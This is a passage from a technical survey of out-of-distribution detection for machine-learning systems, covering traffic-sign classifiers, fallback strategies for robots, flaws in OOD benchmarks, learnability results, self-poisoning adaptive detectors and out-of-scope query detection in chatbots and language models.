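|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese direction sign, in China | no | yes | no |
| Stop sign in a downpour | yes | no | yes |
| Rare European sign | yes | yes | no |
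| New European warning sign | yes | yes | no |
| Kitchen, sent by a faulty camera feed | yes | yes | no |

The location rule identifies the Chinese sign as foreign, and the rain rule catches a picture that the image detector accepted. But the last three rows are identical, even though the rare sign already has a correct label, the new sign needs one, and the kitchen can never have one. Rules help only when the inputs differ in a condition that someone thought to limit and can measure.

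Limits on separate conditions can also miss combinations that are absent from the training data. The data might cover heavy rain in towns and high speeds in dry weather, but contain no pictures taken at high speed in heavy rain. A car driving fast in heavy rain would still be within both limits. A broken rain gauge, or a reading in the wrong unit, can also make an input pass or fail the rules incorrectly.

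Some changes happen while all the measured conditions stay the same. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) gives the example of a model for recognising the valid traffic signs that passenger cars encountered in Germany in 2016. In 2017, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs. A rule based on location would not detect this. A rule based on date would, but taken literally it would also put every German sign out of scope on 1 January 2017, including those that had not changed.

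For limits that nobody anticipated, Kläs suggests adding novelty detection, which means relying on the image score again, with its problems. Rules and scores still work better together than alone, because a failed location check can explain an alarm and a score cannot. Developers can also write rules about the system's outputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that feeds the outputs of several networks into a logical check for impossible combinations. Such a rule might flag a motorway sign in a pedestrian zone, but a fixed rule would also flag a real sign that someone had put in the wrong place.

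### Splitting uncertainty by its source

Another approach asks why an answer might be wrong. Kläs describes a scheme that he and Vollmer proposed in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (2018), which divides uncertainty into three layers:

- **Model fit** is the uncertainty that comes from the model's own errors, measured on test data.
- **Data quality** is the extra uncertainty from poor inputs, such as dark or unfocused pictures.
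- **Scope compliance** is the likelihood that the model is working within its intended scope.

Suppose a sign classifier is wrong on 2% of clear test pictures and 10% of foggy ones. Fog then adds 8 percentage points to the uncertainty from model fit. If the car is now in fog, and its position and other checks give a 99% chance that it is within the intended scope, a cautious estimate assumes that every answer outside the scope is wrong:

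P(wrong) ≤ 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109

The 10% error rate comes from labelled pictures taken in fog. The 99% has to come from information about where and how people are using the model, because no test on German signs can supply it.

The scheme also explains why a classifier may be bad at assessing its own inputs. A picture's low resolution does not help a network identify the sign in it, so training may remove that information from the network's features. But that information does help estimate the chance of an error, so Kläs suggests estimating uncertainty with a separate model that can use measurements of light, focus and resolution.

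The rare European sign does not fit easily into any of the three layers. It is within the scope, and its picture may be clear, so the uncertainty should appear under model fit. But model fit is usually measured as the average error rate over the test set. If a sign makes up one in 100,000 test pictures and the classifier misreads every example of it, that average rises by only 0.001 percentage points. The scheme could then report a clear picture within scope and a low chance of error. Developers could estimate the error for each sign separately, but they would need enough examples of the rare sign.

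Foggy pictures may also be too rare in the test data for a reliable estimate. Generative models can add fog to clear pictures, but the estimate then depends on how realistic the fog is. The estimates are also difficult to check, because a single wrong answer doesn't show that the model was wrong to give a 10% chance of error. Developers can only check whether about a tenth of many such answers are wrong.

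Researchers have tried to estimate scope compliance from the inputs themselves. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes work at Kläs's institute that uses statistical distances to do this while a system runs, for German traffic signs and for detecting people. One common distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares two cumulative distributions and takes the largest gap between them:

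D = max over t of |F_new(t) − F_ref(t)|

F_new(t) is the share of recent inputs with a value of at most t, and F_ref(t) is the corresponding share in the reference distribution. With 100 independent inputs from an unchanged continuous distribution, D exceeds about 0.136 5% of the time. A larger value suggests that the stream as a whole has changed, but it does not show which inputs are foreign.

The inputs from a moving car are not independent. Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a perception model may be trained on shuffled pictures from many trips in all kinds of weather, while a single trip may have only one kind. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 100 in a little over three seconds, all showing much the same street, so D could easily exceed 0.136 on an ordinary road. The system would have to compare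 longer periods, which delays the alarm, or use a reference that matches the current conditions.

### Choosing a response

Different causes call for different responses. Hodge and colleagues note that a car may need to treat a blurred sign differently from a kind of sign that was not in its training data. The table lists reasonable responses, assuming the system or a person has identified the cause.

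| Cause | Example | What the system does now | What the developers do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input with little training data | Rare European sign | Continue with caution and rely less on the classifier | Collect and label more examples |
| Poor picture | Fog on the lens | Check the sensor, take another picture, and fall back if the problem continues | Repair the camera and test with similar pictures |
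| Conditions beyond the written limits | Heavier rain than the ODD allows | Fall back to reduced operation or hand over to a person | Decide whether to extend the ODD |
| New class in the intended setting | New European warning sign | Hand over to a person, or drive as if there were a hazard | Add a label and collect examples |
| Input that can have no right label | Kitchen | Reject the classifier's answer and find another source of information | Find out how the picture reached the classifier |

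Identifying the cause precisely isn't always necessary. Suppose the losses below are in arbitrary units, and p is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong.

| Action | Cost if the answer is right | Cost if the answer is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Slow down | 1 | 10 | 1 + 9p |
| Stop | 20 | 5 | 20 − 15p |

Continuing has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 1.1%, and stopping has the lowest when p is above about 79%. Slowing down is best in the wide range between, so even a rough estimate of p can be good enough. The losses depend on the situation. On a motorway, stopping could be worse than slowing down whether the classifier is right or wrong, in which case it would never be the best of the three choices.

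How much an alarm matters also depends on what the system is doing. Sinha and colleagues compare a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. The bird may be more unusual, but missing the tree is more likely to cause a crash. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained only in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is outside its training data and may make its network very uncertain, but stopping the robot would be a mistake because the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions.

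### Systems that cannot simply stop

A photo app can decline to label a picture without much harm. A home robot can refuse to pick up an unfamiliar object, which may be better than dropping it. For a drone in the air or a car on a motorway, doing nothing is also an action and may be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose some action, even when a monitor indicates that one of its models is unreliable.

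If a drone's object detector becomes unreliable, the drone could land or continue in a safe but degraded state. Landing can be dangerous, because the drone might come down on a busy road, and finding a safe place to land may require the detector that has just failed. The fallback therefore needs its own source of information and its own safety argument. Handing over to a person has similar problems. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 100 km/h has to drive itself for about 140 metres in the meantime.

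Some newer systems generate a fallback plan when an alarm goes off. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to generate fallback plans for mobile robots. A plan counts as safe if it keeps the robot away from states similar to known failures. This test is reasonable for familiar dangers, but an out-of-distribution situation may involve a failure nobody has recorded.

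Another design switches to a simpler safety controller when a short forecast shows that the system could reach a dangerous state. This design does not have to determine whether a strange sign is rare or foreign, but it requires reliable estimates of the car's position and surroundings, which may depend on the same camera.

The pattern of errors over time also matters. Suppose a drone's obstacle detector misses 10% of obstacles in each picture, independently, and a crash becomes likely after three misses in a row. The chance of three straight misses is 0.1%. If the drone flies at night and the miss rate rises to 60%, the chance is about 22%. A monitor that treats each picture separately might allow an occasional miss in both cases, so Sinha and colleagues want monitors to distinguish lasting errors from sporadic ones. Changes in conditions can be sudden, as when the lights fail in a warehouse,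 or slow, as when the plants around an agricultural robot change over weeks.

A robot can sometimes avoid unfamiliar inputs. For example, a drone that has little data about sharp turns in strong wind can fly more gently in those conditions. This means fewer alarms and fallbacks, but it slows deliveries. It also affects what the drone can learn, because data collected only while flying slowly may not reflect how other drones and people react when it flies fast.

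A detector that is too sensitive or too slow can create risks. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it, and that the problem gets worse when real anomalies are rare. More complex detectors also tend to be slower, and few papers report how long their detectors take, let alone the worst case. This counts against using DISC on a fast-moving robot, even if it identifies the cause better than a single score does.

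### Learning from alarms

Collecting more data can fill gaps in the training set, but a fleet of robots produces far more than anyone can store or label. Sinha and colleagues note that a small drone has to decide during the flight which data to keep. They suggest labelling the inputs the model is most uncertain about. Saving only the moments before a crash would not be enough, because crashes should be extremely rare even if individual models often make mistakes.

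That method would find many foggy or partly covered signs, but it would miss a rare sign that the classifier labels as a common one with high confidence, because the detector wouldn't flag it. Developers could also label a random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted. This wastes effort on ordinary pictures, but it is one of the few ways to find errors that the classifier makes with high confidence and the detector doesn't flag.

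New data does not automatically fix the problem either. If all the new pictures of a rare sign come from one snowy village, the classifier may learn to recognise the sign by the snow. Robot data comes in separate journeys, and Sinha and colleagues suggest using that division so that training can favour patterns that hold across many places and conditions.

If developers add a label or extend the limits, they may also need to retrain the detector and update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Without retraining, the detector might still reject the new European sign even if the classifier now classifies it correctly.

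### What safety requirements ask of a detector

A requirement such as "detect unusual inputs reliably" is too vague to test. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of OOD inputs that the detector must catch. The right numbers depend on what the rest of the system does after the detector misses an input.

Goldman and Tsotsos describe the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety integrity levels, which are general standards that limit how often a part may fail. For a part that a system uses infrequently, the limit ranges from one failure in ten uses at the lowest level to one in 10,000 at the highest. If each OOD input counts as one use of the detector and each miss as a failure, the largest DINOv2 model in Li and colleagues' tests would not meet the lowest level, because it accepted about a third of the texture images even with its better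 score.

This comparison is harsh, because a missed texture may cause no accident and other parts of the system may catch the error. But a detector that meets the limit on one set of images may still fail to meet it on the road. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe".

More specific guidance is still developing. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a specification from Germany's standards institute, covers quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. In 2025, Hodge and colleagues still saw a need for a standard for verifying and validating how autonomous systems handle OOD inputs. They want it to combine several measures, because a detector with a high AUROC can still make too many dangerous misses.

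A developer would struggle to establish the required safety through testing alone. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target of at most one failure per 100 million driving hours for road vehicles. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a developer would need about 300 million hours of representative driving without failure, or roughly 34,000 years for one car. The developer therefore also has to rely on separate sensors, written limits and fallbacks, and show that they do not all fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

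## How detectors are tested, and what the scores leave out

To measure how many OOD inputs a detector misses, researchers need some OOD inputs, which they usually take from a second dataset. They train a classifier on one collection of images, such as CIFAR-10, then treat held-out images from that collection as normal and every image in the second as OOD. They then measure how well the detector's scores separate the two sets.

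In this test, "outside" means whatever the researcher put in the second set. A photograph of a frog is normal if CIFAR-10 is the first dataset and CIFAR-100 the second, and outside if they swap places. Researchers commonly run the test in both directions. A good result shows that the detector can separate these two collections, but it may rely on differences unrelated to what the pictures show. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) excluded two outside sets because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial. They also compared the test settings of more than a hundred papers and found no consistent choice of datasets.

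### Normal objects in the outside sets

Finding an outside set for ImageNet is hard because its standard thousand classes cover so many everyday objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each commonly used outside set. They counted an image as normal if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

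| Outside set | Contents | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species of living things | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from a larger ImageNet collection | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterns on various objects | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that a classifier labelled with high confidence | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs that people had checked | 4.9% |
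| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some of the errors came from overlapping class lists, since Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other errors were accidental, such as a picture of a table knife that also shows a plate, or a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra.

These errors can make a better classifier look worse. One photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for its detector to accept the image, which counted as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector flagged it, which counted as a success.

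Even a perfect detector would get a poor result on such a set. In Species, 57% of the supposedly outside images are normal. A detector that ranked every truly outside image as more anomalous than every normal one could still do no better than chance at separating these mislabeled images from other normal images. Its AUROC would be about 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.715, and its FPR@95 about 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminating images from Species, FPR@95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

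NINCO is a cleaner test set of 5,879 images from 64 classes, each checked by hand. The best detector on average was a vision transformer using the Mahalanobis distance. It still accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which look like ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which look like its bagels. The NINCO paper recommends publishing results for each class, since an average hides such failures, and acknowledges that its 64 classes are not a random sample.

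NINCO includes 17 simple tests, each made of artificial images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. The Mahalanobis distance on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP on the same network rejected them all. Black images are a realistic danger because a blocked or broken camera can produce them. The Mahalanobis distance failed more than one of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers.

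Carefully checked sets have since become more common, but researchers still use the older ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, which contains 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes. It also calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, although Bitterwolf and colleagues had found normal objects in a fifth of its images two years earlier.

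### Near and far test sets

Researchers often divide outside sets into "near" and "far". *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* defines these terms by appearance and meaning. A near set looks like the training images but shows other classes, and a far set differs in both respects. A shifted set shows the same classes but looks different, which is called a covariate shift. For the traffic-sign classifier, images of Chinese warning signs would be a near set, images of kitchens a far set, and images of European signs in snow a shifted set.

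There is no agreed measure of nearness, however. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues judged it by content, counting other small pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They could not do this for ImageNet, whose classes were too varied, so they grouped its outside sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that ImageNet's near sets are harder therefore follows partly from how they were defined.

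Some popular tests have become too easy to be informative. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* cites a vision transformer with an AUROC above 0.995 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. To make a harder test, the researchers trained an image generator to produce pictures that resemble the training images but make several classifiers disagree about the label. Leading detectors did consistently worse on these pictures. But disagreement between classifiers is also used as a detection score, so choosing test images this way may favour detectors that use that score. A generated picture that fits none of the training classes may also depict nothing, and so not test whether a detector recognises new classes.

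In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) made test sets that more closely match the different kinds of outside input. From 92 categories of underwater images from Daya Bay in China, they used 54 of plankton as normal, 26 of other plankton as near, and 12 of bubbles, particles and other clutter as far. They also added images that no plankton camera would record, such as house numbers. The table gives FPR@95, so lower is better.

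| Detector | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.3% | 37.3% | 47.4% |
| Energy | 23.6% | 57.4% | 36.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 44.6% | 21.4% | 0% |
| ViM | 23.1% | 13.8% | 0.01% |

ViM, which combines information from the features and the logits, did best overall. The Mahalanobis distance was much better at rejecting bubbles than unfamiliar plankton, while the energy score showed the opposite pattern. Testing on a mix of the two would have hidden this difference, which matters to the people running the survey because a biologist could name the unfamiliar plankton but not the bubbles.

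These figures are probably too favourable, because Han and colleagues reported each detector with the network that gave the best test results. For the energy score, this was one network for the other plankton and another for the far sets, so the contrast between those results may come partly from the change of network. The Mahalanobis distance used the same network in all three columns.

### Tuning on one outside set and testing on another

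Most detectors have a threshold or other settings that someone has to choose. If researchers choose them using the same kind of outside images as in the final test, they have given the detector information that it will not have in use. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets, called OD-test:

1. Train the detector on a dataset of normal images.
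2. Choose its settings using a second dataset of outside images.
3. Measure its accuracy on new normal images and a third dataset of outside images.

They repeated this for every compatible combination of their datasets, 308 in all. One method was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but when the outside images came from the third, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for chance. ODIN, the best method on large images, averaged less than 80%.

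The problem is not specific to the old networks in that study. OD-test also reveals a failure that AUROC cannot show. A detector might score every outside image above every normal one, giving it an AUROC of 1, but still accept many flower images as normal because its threshold was set using images of house numbers, which scored much higher.

Similarly, OpenOOD tunes detectors on outside classes that do not appear in the test, and it also keeps the classes of any outliers used in training out of the test. In the first version, some of those outlier classes overlapped with the test classes, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

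### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods. The table gives AUROC for four that need no special training. ASH simplifies a network's features before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
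| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method scored best on every dataset. ASH had the best results in this table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Training the ImageNet classifier with AugMix, which adds altered versions of the training images, raised ASH's near score to 0.822, the highest that Zhang and colleagues report. The project has a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit results.

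Contamination makes the near score for ImageNet, 0.822, hard to interpret. That score is the average over NINCO and a version of SSB-hard. If that version is as contaminated as the one Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, a perfect detector would score about 0.79 on it and average about 0.90 over the two datasets. The same calculation gives about 0.95 for the far sets, where ASH scored 0.957. The contamination rates are rough estimates, so the small excess may only reflect errors in them. But a detector can also exceed the calculated value by flagging images whose normal objects the classifier failed to recognise.

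Papers are also hard to compare because they don't all define FPR@95 the same way. Zhang and colleagues define it the other way round, as the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outside inputs. The two definitions can give very different scores. Han and colleagues report that a detector called OpenMax, tested on the unfamiliar plankton, accepted 89% of outside images under one definition and flagged 17% of normal images under the other.

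### Counting shifted images as normal

The tests so far measure how well detectors reject new classes, but not whether they reject unusual pictures of familiar ones. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds such pictures to the normal set and keeps the outside sets the same. The added pictures include noisy or blurred images, images in other artistic styles, and new photographs that other researchers collected for the ImageNet classes.

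Near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors. MSP, for example, fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. Many detectors therefore tend to flag unrepresented inputs that still have a correct label. Zhang and colleagues object that a person would not call a blurry dog an unknown object, and that rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it.

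That ability is limited, though. The standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 76% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 54% of the enlarged normal set. If a detector flags a blurry image of a dog, the full-spectrum test counts that as a mistake, even if the classifier would have called the dog a cat.

### Judging a detector by the classifier's errors

Guérin and colleagues propose to judge a detector by whether it flags the inputs a classifier gets wrong and accepts those it gets right. This tests the detector against the classifier's scope, the set of inputs it classifies correctly, instead of the training distribution. The detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog if the classifier recognises the dog and flag it otherwise, so researchers do not have to decide how much blur puts an image outside the distribution.

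To compare the two goals, they used three normal datasets, each with nine outside sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the classifier. With two networks for each, this gave 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to flag every outside image and accept every normal one.

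Even with new classes, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios, because the classifier also made mistakes on normal images. With the other outside sets, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the classifier got right. Which of six real detectors did best also depended on the goal. One that draws boxes around the training features caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images.

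Leaving out the training images that the classifier had mislabelled also improved that detector. Those images often have unusual features, so including them stretches the boxes. Without them, a simple version of the detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were justified barely changed.

The 7% depends on how many OOD images are in the test. Suppose 100,000 inputs include 100 OOD ones, and the classifier is wrong on 2% of the rest. It makes 1,998 errors on normal inputs and 100 on OOD ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only about 5% of the errors. If the test had as many OOD inputs as normal ones, the same detector would catch about 98%.

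Like accuracy, this measure is undefined for inputs with no right answer unless the developer adds a rule. Guérin and colleagues count every answer on a new class as an error, and a developer can do the same for images of kitchens or static. This rule is sensible if the developer only needs to know whether to use the answer. But it groups kitchen images with misread stop signs, so if misread signs are much more common, a detector could score well while accepting every kitchen image.

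The measure also needs labels, which benchmark datasets have, as Guérin and colleagues point out, but unsampled parts of the problem space do not.

### What a test set assumes about unknown inputs

Any test on a fixed outside set assumes that the inputs in use will be similar enough to the test inputs for the results to carry over. Learning theory shows why some such assumption is necessary. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable without restrictions on the outside distribution. A detection problem is learnable if some method, given enough training data, gets close to the best possible detector for every pair of normal and outside distributions under consideration.

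In the earlier sensor example, a fault that adds 2 and a fault that subtracts 2 need different detectors, and no number of healthy readings is enough to determine which one to use.

Fang, Li and colleagues prove several such impossibility results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), but note that some of the required conditions may not hold in practice. If the only possible fault were one that adds 2, for example, the difficulty would disappear. A benchmark also restricts the possibilities, though this restriction is usually unstated.

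The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* also requires nearly all of an OOD distribution's probability to lie where the normal distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars meet this requirement if the normal data show only animals, but the faulty sensor's readings do not, because they overlap with healthy ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing what "enough data" means. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough in every allowed case. If the required size can differ from case to case, which is called non-uniform learnability, several negative results become positive.

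Suppose healthy readings lie between 0 and 1 with some gaps, and faulty readings fall inside the gaps. A detector can flag any reading further than a distance r from all its training readings, with r shrinking as the sample grows. With enough data, this works whether faulty readings are at least 0.1 or at least 0.001 from any healthy one, but the smaller distance requires far more data. No sample size is enough for every possible distance. A developer who knows only that there is some minimum distance can conclude that the detector will eventually work, but not whether the available data are enough.

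### When foreign inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of out-of-distribution images, but a deployed system may rarely receive one. Most of its alarms can then be false, as in the earlier example with conformal p-values. If 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, a detector that catches 95% of such inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones raises 5,090 alarms in 100,000 inputs, of which only 95, or about 2%, are correct.

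In a test with equal numbers of normal and foreign inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Shafaei and colleagues used equal numbers so that methods could not benefit from information about which kind was more common, and left developers to adjust for their own applications. AUROC does not reveal the problem either.

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is out-of-distribution and a detector catches 95% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 0.095% of normal inputs if half of its alarms are to be right. Measuring such a low rate takes many normal images. OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test has 9,000, so the estimate would depend on about nine wrongly flagged images. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would average 1.5 false alarms a second, although they would tend to come in runs because consecutive pictures are alike.

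In plankton monitoring the proportions are reversed. Han and colleagues note that valuable images are rare and most of the stream is noise. Suppose 1,000 images include 10 of the wanted plankton and 990 of bubbles. At the threshold that accepts 95% of wanted images, ViM would also accept about 137 of the bubble images, so only 6% or 7% of the accepted images would show plankton. A biologist could still have a lot of sorting to do, even though ViM achieved an AUROC of 0.976 on the bubbles and particles.

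### Inputs that someone chooses

These calculations treat each input as a random draw, which is a poor assumption when people have a reason to deceive the system. In 2010, Sommer and Paxson argued that in network security an anomaly is not the same as an attack. A detector could therefore find every anomaly and still be poor at identifying attacks. For example, a company that copies all its files to a new data centre produces unusual but harmless traffic, and the activity of a thief with a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee's.

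An attacker can also choose inputs that the detector scores as normal. If a detector catches 99% of the foreign inputs in a test set, a random input of the same kind has a 1% chance of getting through, but someone who finds one that gets through may be able to reuse it. The average is then a poor measure of the risk, and a developer needs to know how hard such inputs are to find. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can easily defeat existing OOD detectors, and that adding a detector gives them one more component to attack. They also mention a privacy risk, because some detectors store features of their training examples.

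### Detectors that learn from their own alarms

Even without an attacker, the order in which inputs arrive can cause trouble. Some detectors update themselves in use, without labels, by storing the inputs that look most foreign as examples of what to flag. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied how this can go wrong when foreign inputs come in bursts:

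1. A batch arrives that contains only normal inputs.
2. The detector still stores the strangest few of them as foreign.
3. Normal inputs that resemble the stored ones now get higher scores.
4. The detector stores more normal inputs from the next batch.

Let ρ be the share of stored examples that are really normal, and suppose the chance that the next stored example is also normal is a + bρ. When b is below 1, ρ settles at

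ρ* = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.04 and b = 0.5, 8% of the stored examples end up wrong. If a stays the same and b rises to 0.95, the share is 80%. Balachandran measured an overall b of about 0.95, which he attributes to the rule of storing a fixed fraction of every batch.

One researcher compared detectors with and without updates on 96 combinations of data and features from image, text and document models. When at most 10% of inputs were foreign and the foreign inputs came in bursts, more than 90% of the examples stored as "foreign" were actually normal. AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates. With 1% foreign inputs, updating lowered AUROC in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41. The average loss was smaller, 0.114, when he repeated the experiment with new random seeds.

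His remedy is to compare each input with a fixed set of normal examples before deciding whether to store it. The share of wrong examples then never exceeded 11.1%. But the repaired detector still ranks inputs by its original score, so its AUROC is exactly that of a detector that never learned during use. These results come from one independent researcher using his own test settings, and other groups have yet to confirm them.

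But leaving a detector unchanged can produce too many false alarms. In the same study, thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal inputs flagged 19.4%, because the normal test data differed slightly from the training data. Balachandran's method for resetting the threshold from the unlabelled stream lowered the average false-alarm rate to 4.2% in the affected cases, and kept a median of about 67% of the detections that an ideally chosen threshold would have made.

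He also proves that some loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 1,000 inputs include 50 foreign ones that look exactly like the strangest tenth of normal inputs. That tenth contains 95 of the 950 normal inputs, so 145 inputs look strange. The same stream could come from 1,000 normal inputs whose distribution has drifted so that 145 look strange. A detector that must keep false alarms at or below 10% in the second case can flag only 100 of the 145. Because the two streams are identical, it has to behave the same way in the first case, where it will catch at most 69% of the foreign inputs on average. More unlabelled data would not help. Someone would have to examine some of the strange inputs to find out what they are.

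## Language and multimodal models, whose problem space is set by their use

Someone who tests a detector on CIFAR-10 can look through the training images and see what they lack. Large language models, by contrast, learn from vast collections of text that their developers often do not publish, so outsiders cannot check whether an input resembles the training data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that the data are so broad that examples from outside them are hard to find, and that training has several phases, so it is unclear which phase defines the training distribution.

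A correct answer is weak evidence that a model trained on a particular page. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions whose reference answers came from pages dated after a cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B has a published knowledge cut-off earlier than all of those pages, yet it scored 19.8% without access to any documents, the highest accuracy of the models tested. It attempted most of the questions, so some of its correct answers were presumably guesses.

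A general-purpose model has no fixed list of labels and can reply to almost any text, so the people who deploy it have to set the boundary of its problem space. If a bank uses the model to answer questions about accounts, a question about chest pain is outside the problem space, even if the model could answer it well. The same question could be inside the problem space if the model were deployed on a hospital's website.

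The bank's assistant can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse:

| Failure | Example | Is there a right answer? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A question about fees in a dialect with little written text | yes | Answer, but confirm the meaning |
| Request outside the permitted use | "Why does my chest hurt?" | perhaps, but not for a bank to give | Decline and refer the customer to a doctor |
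| Question without an answer | "How much interest will I earn?", with no sum or rate | not as asked | Ask for the missing details |

A detector of unusual text might flag the dialect and accept the other two, which are in ordinary English.

### Out-of-scope queries

Older chatbots use a classifier that assigns each query to an intent, the action the user wants, such as transferring money. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now called CLINC150, to test how such classifiers handle queries that match none of their intents. It contains 1,200 of these out-of-scope queries, along with 150 queries for each of 150 intents from ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking.

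Paid online workers wrote the queries. Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none. Others came from prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, though only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope. The out-of-scope queries resemble the rest in style and often in topic. For example, asking the assistant to text one's mother is in scope, but asking it to create a contact for her is not. This similarity makes the test harder than one that draws its out-of-scope inputs from an unrelated dataset.

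Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the test with RoBERTa, a language model they trained on the dataset, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they gave only a list of the intents and the option to answer "out of scope". The table compares their results with 2019 results for BERT, then a leading language model, and Rasa, a platform for building chatbots. The "extra label" is a 151st class for out-of-scope queries.

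| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with a confidence threshold (2019) | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT with an extra label, 100 examples (2019) | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT with an extra label, 250 examples (2019) | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa with an extra label, 250 examples (2019) | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa with an extra label, 250 examples (2026) | 96.0% | 58.1% |
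| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples (2026) | 89.2% | 85.6% |

Larson and colleagues found that classifiers with high in-scope accuracy still missed many out-of-scope queries. Claude caught far more of them, but it also wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope queries, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa (calculated from other figures in the 2026 paper). Adding a confidence threshold to RoBERTa might have closed part of the gap in catching out-of-scope queries.

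RoBERTa and Claude were about equally accurate over the whole test, at 89.1% and 88.5%, but 18% of the test queries were out of scope. If only 5% were, RoBERTa would lead by 94.1% to 89.0%. Even then, RoBERTa might not be the better choice. Larson and colleagues argue that accepting an out-of-scope query is worse than rejecting a valid one, because the first error gives the user a completely wrong response, while the second usually just makes the user try again.

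Rodrigues and Vas also split the intents into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each. RoBERTa, trained on one app, scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it could output only the labels it had learned. Claude scored about 94% on both when given the relevant list of intents, so a developer could change its problem space by editing text. Its median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. The study covers only one large language model, and Rodrigues and Vas draw on their experience of running a commercial voice platform that needs new intents for every customer.

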